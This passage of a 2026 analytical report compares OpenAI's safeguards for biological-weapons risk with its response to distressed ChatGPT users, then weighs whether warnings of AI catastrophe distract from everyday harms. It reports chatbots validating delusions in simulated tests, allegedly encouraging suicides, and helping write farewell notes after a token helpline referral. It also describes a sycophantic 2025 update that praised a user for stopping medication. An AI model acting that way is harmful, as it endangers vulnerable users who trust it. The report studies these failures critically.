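The three groups add up to 2.96 million, which is presumably how Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* got its "roughly three million". But OpenAI notes that some users show more than one sign, so this total counts them more than once. The total would be lowest, at 1.2 million, if the people with suicidal signs were the same people who were unusually attached to ChatGPT and included everyone with signs of psychosis. So if OpenAI's shares are right, the real number is between 1.2 and 2.96 million.

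ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The same shares of one billion users would be between 1.5 and 3.7 million people, though the shares may well have changed.

The shares are uncertain because the signs are rare and a detector makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, that would be about 800,000 people, more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

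The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been in distress anyway (about one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year). Estimating the harm requires knowing how often the chatbot answered them badly, and OpenAI gave only relative changes. It said an update had cut undesired responses in real use by 65% for psychosis and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people with suicidal signs got one important answer a week, the first case would leave 42,000 bad answers a week and the second 4,200.

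### What the lawsuits allege

By April 2026 The Observer had identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases in which chatbots were blamed for a death or serious psychiatric harm, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), which republished the newspaper's investigation. The cases involved OpenAI, Google and the role-playing app Character.AI. Some of the lawsuits had been settled and 14 were continuing. A support group called The Human Line had collected another 376 self-reported cases.

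In July, *Public Horrified as OpenAI Pushes "Child After Child Into the Grave"* (Landymore, 2026) described a new lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a young mother's suicide. PBS reported that Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for allegedly hiding ChatGPT's risks, and that several states had opened a joint investigation in addition to the Federal Trade Commission's.

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after talking with ChatGPT for months. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI responded that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used the chatbot, and that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also says that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. The claim about earlier risk factors is serious because it bears on whether he would have died without ChatGPT.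 The claim about the terms may help OpenAI in court, but it is a poor safety argument because a suicidal teenager cannot be relied on to follow a rule against self-harm.

Experiments isolate the chatbot's contribution better than lawsuits do. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested how five chatbots responded to a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. According to the Pulitzer Center article, Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. Since all five faced the same kind of user, the differences must come from how the companies built them. The test shows that a company has a good deal of control over the risk, though it doesn't show how many people chatbots have harmed.

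### Which risk OpenAI prepared for in advance

OpenAI prepared for biological weapons well before it had a case to respond to. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), it predicted that its upcoming models would reach its "High" threshold for biology and said it would not be acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It had already put early versions of those safeguards on models below the threshold, such as o3. In July, it treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" as a precaution, without firm evidence that the agent had reached that threshold.

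OpenAI waited longer to act on users' distress than on biological weapons. It had tested its models on suicide and self-harm for years, but it missed the scale of the disturbing conversations people were having with ChatGPT. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times article, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Two months later, the company published its estimates and added emotional reliance and psychosis to the standard tests for new models.

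This order of events fits the idea that companies act early on the risks they name as priorities, while accidents and lawsuits force them to act on others. The comparison is imperfect because people had worried about AI and biological weapons for years, and governments had asked companies about the risk, whereas few people in 2022 predicted that a chatbot would talk its users into delusions.

OpenAI's leaders have changed what they say about distress more than they have changed the framework. In December 2025 Altman, the chief executive, advertised for a new Head of Preparedness to run the company's work on severe risks. He wrote that OpenAI had seen "a preview" that year of how models could affect mental health, and then mentioned their growing skill at finding security flaws. Security was already a tracked category in the framework, but a year later OpenAI still has not added mental health,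 even though Altman raised it publicly when advertising this very job.

In October 2026 Altman said that OpenAI follows expert guidance on suicidal users but that the experts are unsure how best to handle such crises. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT before her death, rejected his response and asked OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. If the experts are as unsure as Altman says, that is a good reason to give them the data.

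### How good the tests are

OpenAI tests a model's biological skills during training, which gives early warning, and compares the results with experts' scores. The real-world meaning of these scores is much less clear. OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

The best check is to compare novices who have a chatbot with novices who don't. In the summer of 2025 the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial with 153 people, who attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with chatbots finished the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, but the true effect could be anything from a slight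 hindrance to more than a doubling.

Chatbots seem to help more with planning. In a small trial at Anthropic the same year, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a written weapons plan as people with only the internet. Both trials used models that are now well over a year old. GPT-6 Astra scored more than double the experts' average on virology questions, which is a reason to expect chatbots to help more today, although answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out.

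With users in distress, the difficulty is grading the answers. OpenAI's automated grader rated the October 2025 model's behavior as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 hard conversations about psychosis and similar problems, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who rated a different set of replies found 39% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Both results show improvement, but they give very different impressions of its size. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

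Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, has run by far the largest outside evaluation. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the nonprofit simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and scored dozens of models on 14 behaviors. To help make the simulated users talk more like real ones, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the chats themselves.

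Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. But most helped too readily with suicide-related fiction, farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Often a single reply urged the user to get support and then supplied the harmful material, so it would pass a test that only looked for a helpline number.

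Simulations can also misjudge the product people use, because researchers normally run automated tests through the developer interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared that interface with ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface and found that the models behaved quite differently in the two. The study covered only 56 conversations of 20 turns each, but two research assistants graded every one, alongside GPT-5. In the chat interface, the newer ChatGPT-5 flattered users and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did, which matches the direction of change that Transluce found.

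Neither risk, then, has a test that measures the harm itself. But the harm to users in distress is already happening in conversations OpenAI stores. A company can compare its tests with real chats and correct the tests, as Transluce did with its simulated users. No company can check its biological weapons tests against a real attack until one has happened.

### Safeguards and the people who run them

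OpenAI uses several safeguards against biological misuse. It trains the model to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones only in general terms. Monitoring systems cover every product that uses its most advanced models and block answers that look unsafe, and people review some of the flagged cases. OpenAI may suspend the user's account and, in egregious cases, tell the police. It also pairs biologists with people skilled at breaking AI safeguards, because few people can do both jobs. Finally, it protects the model's weights from theft.

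This approach works partly because refusing does little harm. A student who doesn't get detailed laboratory instructions from ChatGPT can ask a supervisor, and OpenAI has been developing separate access for vetted institutions. Refusing is a much worse option when somebody says they want to die, because a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave that person with nobody to talk to.

The safeguards for distress therefore try to steer the conversation. OpenAI trains its models to recognize distress, avoid confirming delusions and point people to crisis lines. It moves some sensitive conversations to safer models and suggests breaks during long sessions. It has also introduced parental controls, but a report in October found that ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents (covered in Chakarian, 2026).

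A newer ChatGPT safeguard addresses danger that becomes clear only over time by letting the model use a short safety summary of earlier warning signs when it answers a later message. OpenAI uses this for self-harm and harm to others, and says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. If it does, work on these everyday harms could also strengthen defenses against catastrophic ones.

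OpenAI hasn't published how many employees work on either risk, so staffing is hard to compare. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the October 2025 update by writing model answers, rating replies or giving advice. They came from an outside network, and the figure doesn't show how many hours they worked. Andrea Vallone, who helped shape ChatGPT's responses to people in crisis, was due to leave at the end of that year, according to Gizmodo.

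Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages for the worst conversations and can't keep up. Sarah, who used to do the work, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. In August 2025, OpenAI had described a small team that reviews threats against other people and can ban accounts. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police at that time, out of concern for users' privacy.

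Workload explains some of the strain. Testing whether a model can help with virology takes about the same effort however many people use it, but reading distressing chats takes more staff as the number of users grows, unless software does more of the sorting. A company could therefore assign equal numbers of staff to the two risks and still have far too few chat reviewers.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Even the members of OpenAI's eight-person council of outside wellbeing experts don't know how the company arrived at its figure for psychosis and mania, according to the Observer investigation. Disclosure is improving a little. Chakarian reports that OpenAI has released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, and *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says a Community Safety Report will follow in 2027.

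### Who can delay a release

For biology, OpenAI's written rule requires a "High" model to have sufficient safeguards before release. The company says this can mean delaying the release, restricting who can use the model or switching off features, "even if it disappoints users". Its leaders can still overrule their own experts, but they would be going against a published commitment.

In April 2025 no such rule protected distressed users. OpenAI was comparing versions of an update to GPT-4o. The version staff called "HH" did best because people who tried it came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. OpenAI released the update on April 25. Among other things, the chatbot praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and left their family. OpenAI withdrew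 the update within days.

The right people gave the warning at the right time, but data showing that users liked the product outweighed it. Nobody had decided in advance how much flattery was too much, so the team had only its judgment to set against the data.

Expert advice has had limited influence since then too. The wellbeing council opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic conversations, but OpenAI at first decided to go ahead. It shelved the feature in March 2026, after employees objected and investors worried about business customers and regulators. The council's objection may have contributed, but The Observer's account suggests that it was not enough on its own.

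OpenAI now tests how every new model responds to users in distress before releasing it. This is better than relying on an informal warning, but OpenAI still does not give a number for the "safety bar" in its Astra card.

### Distress under OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's own criteria for tracking a risk don't exclude distress as clearly as one might expect.

| Test | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Lawsuits and experiments describe how a chatbot could worsen a crisis |
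| Measurable | Mostly passes | Tests and real chats exist, but clinicians often disagree about the answers |
| Severe | Disputed | Deaths could reach the thousands only by adding up many separate cases |
| Net new | Partly passes | Suicidal distress is old, but a machine that helps build a delusion is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes for deaths | Many people recover from a psychotic episode, but nobody can undo a suicide |

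Whether harm to chatbot users in distress meets OpenAI's test depends on severity, because the test requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The Observer's 26 cases and The Human Line's 376 come to about 400, many of them not fatal. Reported cases are surely an undercount, but nobody knows by how much. If bad answers led one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people with suicidal signs to take their own lives, 1,200 people would die, while a rate of one in 100,000 would mean 12 deaths. No published evidence shows which rate is closer to the truth, and some good answers presumably prevent deaths as well.

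However, the test covers what a risk *could* do, and OpenAI interprets that word broadly elsewhere. It tracks AI self-improvement based on a long and partly speculative chain of events. By that standard, a product with a billion weekly users that sometimes encourages suicidal people could plausibly cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI's severity test, unlike California's law, doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, which undercuts the possible reply that the framework is for sudden disasters rather than accumulated ones.

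A better reason to keep distress out of the framework is that tracked categories have thresholds of ability, which assume that a more capable model is more dangerous. This holds for virology, but the trend for distress has mostly gone the other way. GPT-5.2 recognized users in crisis much better than GPT-4o did. The danger to these users depends on how a chatbot tends to behave, so a sensible limit would be a maximum rate of bad answers. OpenAI could write such a rule, but it would differ from the others in the framework.

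### Whether the unequal treatment is justified

People who defend the stricter treatment of biology usually start from the size of the worst outcome. If there were a one in 10,000 chance each year that a chatbot helped somebody start an epidemic that killed ten million people, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year, perhaps more than chatbots cause through distress. At one in 1,000, it would be 10,000 deaths a year. But nobody can measure this chance, and the laboratory trial found no clear uplift, so a critic can fairly say that OpenAI is weighing a guess against deaths that are already happening.

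People often complain that AI companies neglect users in distress. *OpenAI data shows millions of ChatGPT users exhibit signs of psychological distress*, by sofiaqt, summarizes an essay that accuses the companies of concentrating on bioweapons while millions of users suffer psychological harm now. The essay's figure of 1.2 to 3 million users a week matches the range above, but it counts users who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. The figure is therefore a reason to measure the harm properly, but it doesn't by itself show that distress deserves more effort than pandemics.

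Irreversibility is another reason to treat biology more strictly. Nobody can withdraw a pathogen within days, as OpenAI did with its flattering update, so there is good reason to demand more certainty before releasing a model with dangerous biological skills. But the harm to the people who died is also irreversible, and a chatbot can be hard to withdraw. When OpenAI later tried to retire GPT-4o altogether, users protested so fiercely that it restored the model for paying subscribers and didn't retire it until February 2026. Twelve of the continuing lawsuits involve that model.

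Another argument is that distress doesn't need the processes built for catastrophes because product teams already deal with it. Results since 2025 support this to a fair extent. Transluce and Nicholls both found real improvements, and OpenAI achieved them without a tracked category. Lawsuits and bad publicity gave it strong reasons to act, which a company doesn't get from a pandemic that hasn't happened. But the same product organization chose HH, and a team whose success depends on how often users return is badly placed to judge whether they return too often. The improvements also came after people had died, and xAI did much less in response to the same public criticism of Grok.

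Critics mostly want a release threshold, but a strict absolute one could do harm, particularly while clinicians disagree about a quarter of the answers. If newer models handle distress better, delaying their release keeps people on worse ones.

A relative standard would avoid most of that. OpenAI could promise not to release a model that does significantly worse on distress tests than the one it replaces, unless it first fixes the problem. It already runs this comparison and publishes the results in its system cards. The rule might well have stopped the April 2025 update if the tests had covered flattery and delusions. It would rarely delay a better model. But it wouldn't help if the existing model was already dangerous, so OpenAI would still need a minimum standard.

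The size and permanence of an epidemic are good reasons to spend more on biological safeguards and to accept more false alarms there, but they don't justify leaving distress without a fixed standard for release, because writing one would take nothing away from the work on biology. OpenAI's best excuse for not having one in 2025 was that it had only just begun to measure the problem. That excuse is getting weaker, because the company has since had a year of data, a large outside evaluation and a benchmark that it built with more than 80 mental health experts.

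## Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out everyday harms in public debate

People who think AI companies neglect everyday harms often blame the companies' talk of catastrophe. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 response). Hanna and Bender made a similar case in Scientific American, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. The complaint got much louder in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Within days, the odds of human extinction had become "a gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and the public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

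The complaint about warnings of catastrophe usually combines three claims: the warnings are insincere, perhaps meant to sell a product by making it sound powerful; they draw attention away from harms that are already happening; and they help the largest companies write the rules for their own industry. Any of these could be true while the others are false. A founder who honestly fears extinction could still draw news coverage away from data centers, and a cynical one could try to distract people and fail.

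Critics often combine different objections to warnings of AI catastrophe. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that the warnings are meant to attract investment and that they distract from real damage. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that they misdirect both opposition and regulation.

### What the critics say the companies gain

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argues that warnings about extinction give executives an easy way to avoid dealing with the damage AI already does, whether or not they believe the warnings. Her main evidence is that Sam Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. This backlash gives the companies a motive to change the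 subject, but the timing doesn't show that public debate moved away from existing harms.

In a report that ABC News carried on September 27, the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain, and pointed to the midterm elections and the companies' plans to sell shares when investors were nervous. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to want public favor and the power to set their own safety protocols. Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said Silicon Valley was more comfortable talking about unproven threats than about pollution from data centers, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or war. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

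Shoker's list fits Anthropic badly. The company had spent much of 2026 in a public fight with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is an odd way to keep people from thinking about them. (Pollution and warfare also fall outside everyday harm as this report defines it, so the critics' complaint covers more than chatbot users.)

*Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), which carries a longer part of the same report, quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook. He thinks the biggest AI companies can hold back smaller ones by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors, chipmakers and suppliers of computing power. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said.

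### Scott Alexander's reply

In an October blog post, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all of these stories "clearly false". He first argues that researchers with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

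He also names people who gave up jobs at AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn the public, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, risking $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If warning of catastrophe were such good marketing, LeCun would have good reason to do it too.

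Alexander's other main argument is that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he hoped competing organizations could cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Amodei's 2026 call for everyone to slow down together is similar enough to these earlier ideas that it's hard to attribute to a share sale that year.

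I think Alexander is largely right that the fears are sincere, at least in Amodei's case, but he is wrong that the same evidence refutes the other claims. We can't learn what newspapers print from a survey of academics, or use Amodei's fears in 2013 to determine who benefits from a rule in 2026.

| Argument | Are the warnings insincere? | Do they distract? | Do they help big companies write the rules? |
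|---|---|---|---|
| Companies warned the public before selling shares | Weak evidence that they are | No bearing | No bearing |
| The warnings came as opposition to data centers grew | Weak evidence that they are | Shows a motive, not an effect | No bearing |
| Big companies can look like the safest bet | No bearing | No bearing | Shows an advantage that needs no new rules |
| Independent researchers share the worry | Evidence against | No bearing | No bearing |
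| Leaders voiced it before they had companies | Strong evidence against | No bearing | No bearing |

Alexander adds that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", which is relevant to all three claims. Telling the public that your product might kill everyone invites people to ban it. But a risky strategy can succeed, and investors eagerly bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus.

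### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of the distraction claim, three experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

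Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

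| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's ability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
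| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

(Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests some results will look significant by luck, so they also report figures that correct for this.)

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the critics predict. The exception is the drop in Study 2, which looks like real distraction but narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Study 3 didn't reproduce the drop, and its result is probably more reliable because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Based on its reported statistics, the true effect on impact was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

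Supporters of the result sometimes overstate it too. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that extinction headlines clearly increased concern about immediate risks, but only Study 1 supports this after the correction.

The experiment was also very different from a month of alarming news. Participants saw five headlines once, in 2024, when the subject was less prominent. They could also rate both kinds of risk highly, because they didn't have to choose between them.

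Experts' priorities look less clear-cut when they have to choose among risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to each choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%, followed by power centralization with 24% and disinformation with 22%. The experts evidently didn't split into one camp worried about catastrophe and another worried about everyday harms, as people often do in the public debate.

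### Polls from 2026

The September panic was a rough natural experiment in whether talk of catastrophe crowds out concern about everyday harms. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac asked again at the end of September, after weeks of talk about extinction, and 53% gave the same answer (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Concern about extinction was therefore very common, but it hadn't displaced people's expectation of harm in their own lives.

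Data centers are an even more direct test because Lennard named them as a subject the companies wanted people to forget. Five weeks after her article, ABC News published *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and were also concerned about jobs.

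Quinnipiac asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous agents doing it, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose agents. This doesn't show that people worry more about everyday harms than catastrophe, since a terrorist using a chatbot would also count as a human using AI. The answers offered affect the results too. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when they can, including 37% in a recent Pew poll. More people were negative than positive in all five, though, so the overall negativity isn't the result of one badly worded question.

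If AI companies wanted public favor, they have gained little. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% thought so in an October poll. Trust might have been even lower without the companies' warnings.

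Public concern about AI doesn't always lead to pressure on companies. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to communicate AI risk, argues that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as losing their jobs. An AI company might prefer a public that is frightened but does not act. But if nearer harms move people more, they should be harder for talk of catastrophe to crowd out.

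### Newspaper space, legislators' time and company budgets

Readers can worry about both extinction and everyday harms, but news outlets have limited space for prominent stories. Hoes and Gilardi's result therefore doesn't settle whether extinction stories displace other coverage or change what politicians and companies work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, argues that funding, expertise and regulators' attention are limited too.

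Karl Bode makes the angriest version of the argument about press coverage in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026). He argues that a week or two of doom coverage crowded out reporting on corruption, deregulation and corporate misuse of automation, such as software that makes it harder for patients to get health care. His evidence is screenshots of alarming headlines, which show that the stories ran but not what they replaced. He also accepts that criminals could use AI to make bioweapons or attack a power grid, so he mainly objects to warnings about loss of control.

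Counting articles is a better method. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered online news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that described a harm from AI and to sort the harms into the seven domains of the MIT list. An article could count in several domains. These are the results for the 7,893 American articles in four of the domains.

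| Domain | Share of American articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% |
| AI system safety | 20.0% |

Extinction stories belong mostly in the last row, which also includes articles about ordinary unreliability, so extinction stories' share must be below 20%. The period covers May 2023, when Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Even then, extinction evidently didn't dominate the news for long.

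Human-computer interaction, which includes unsafe reliance on chatbots, got the least coverage of any risk domain, appearing in about 8% of a typical country's articles. Talk of extinction probably wasn't the reason, because most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide came after these articles were published.

Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, largely because of paywalls, so their sample leans towards free news. They also report totals for the whole period, which can't show whether coverage of everyday harms dropped when extinction was in the news. A similar count for autumn 2026 doesn't seem to exist yet, and it would be the most useful missing evidence on this question.

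Anyone who makes that count should report the number of stories on everyday harms as well as their share of coverage. Suppose a newspaper normally runs ten stories a week about AI, eight of them on everyday harms. During a panic it runs 40, of which 24 are about extinction and 16 are about everyday harms. A critic of catastrophe talk could accurately say that the share of stories on everyday harms has halved, from 80% to 40%, while a defender could accurately say that their number has doubled. Lennard, Seymour and Bode all added to that number, since the extinction debate gave them a reason to write about data centers, war and health insurance.

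Legislators' time is scarcer than public attention. The best evidence that talk of catastrophe distracts them is California's SB 53, which leaves out most everyday harms and largely built on frameworks the companies had already written. But American states were also considering separate bills on everyday harms. The Federal Trade Commission, which has its own staff and legal powers and doesn't need press coverage to act, pursued its consumer investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic at the height of the extinction debate.

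The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from everyday harms, but he has changed his mind about its effect on politics as well as on readers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 order on AI, even though they were mostly unwilling to work together. The post goes further and argues that AI ethics has instead hurt AI safety, because fights over AI ethics have made "safety" a dirty word among Republicans in Washington. Both claims are judgements by people who follow the field closely, and neither is based on a count of bills or hearings.

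There is hardly any evidence on whether this crowding out happens in company budgets. OpenAI built a new mental health benchmark in 2026 while also spending heavily on monitoring its agents, so the two kinds of work can grow together. Outsiders can't tell whether the mental health work would have got more money if OpenAI had spent less on monitoring, because it doesn't publish either budget.

### Whether companies lobby for what they say they fear

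The claim that warnings of catastrophe help companies write the rules has two versions that predict opposite behavior. In one, big companies want strict rules that only they can afford to follow, so they would lobby for regulation. In the other, they offer to regulate themselves to avoid strict rules, so they would lobby against it. Critics who count lobbying in either direction as proof make the claim impossible to test.

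An article in The Nation from early in the debate points out that Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if regulation went ahead, while proposing that only companies with enough resources to invest in safety should be allowed to develop AI. This criticism is fair, because the rule he favored would have protected OpenAI and the one he opposed would have burdened it. The sensible test is therefore whether a company supports rules that would hurt its own business.

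OpenAI mostly failed that test in 2024, when it opposed California's SB 1047 and argued that such rules should come from Congress. The bill was a stricter forerunner of SB 53 and was aimed at the catastrophes OpenAI said it feared. OpenAI came to support SB 53 only after that law had taken effect.

Anthropic's lobbying has better matched its stated priority. It asked for changes to SB 1047, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 before he signed it. Amodei now wants a regulator that could block a model's release, and Anthropic's models would be among the first it examined. Anthropic's proposals could still hurt rivals more than Anthropic, which already does much of what the proposals would require.

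The strict-rules version has two further problems. First, SB 53 and Anthropic's own proposals would both largely spare small startups, so they would give incumbents little protection from their smallest competitors, though they could still burden mid-sized ones. Second, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech* notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind talk about extinction, whereas the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly played it down, and that the technology industry broadly opposed SB 1047. The richest incumbents would presumably have used fear of extinction if it were a reliable way to protect their position.

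Rolfes's moat avoids these objections because it requires no law, only that investors and chipmakers prefer the companies that look safest. But a smaller competitor couldn't match Anthropic's spending on computing power even if nobody had ever mentioned safety.

The version of the distraction argument that concerns self-regulation has better support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines the distraction argument premise by premise and rejects much of it. For example, it argues that ChatGPT's success explains the rush of investment in AI more simply than talk of extinction does. Yet it concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

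Something close to this happened two days after the Associated Press report, when six companies signed the White House accord. The accord largely lets them choose the auditors and standards. The companies are not solely to blame for this favorable arrangement, since Amodei had asked for a real regulator and the Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments. Meta also signed, though Mark Zuckerberg had declined to join the warnings, so a company could benefit without talking about catastrophe.
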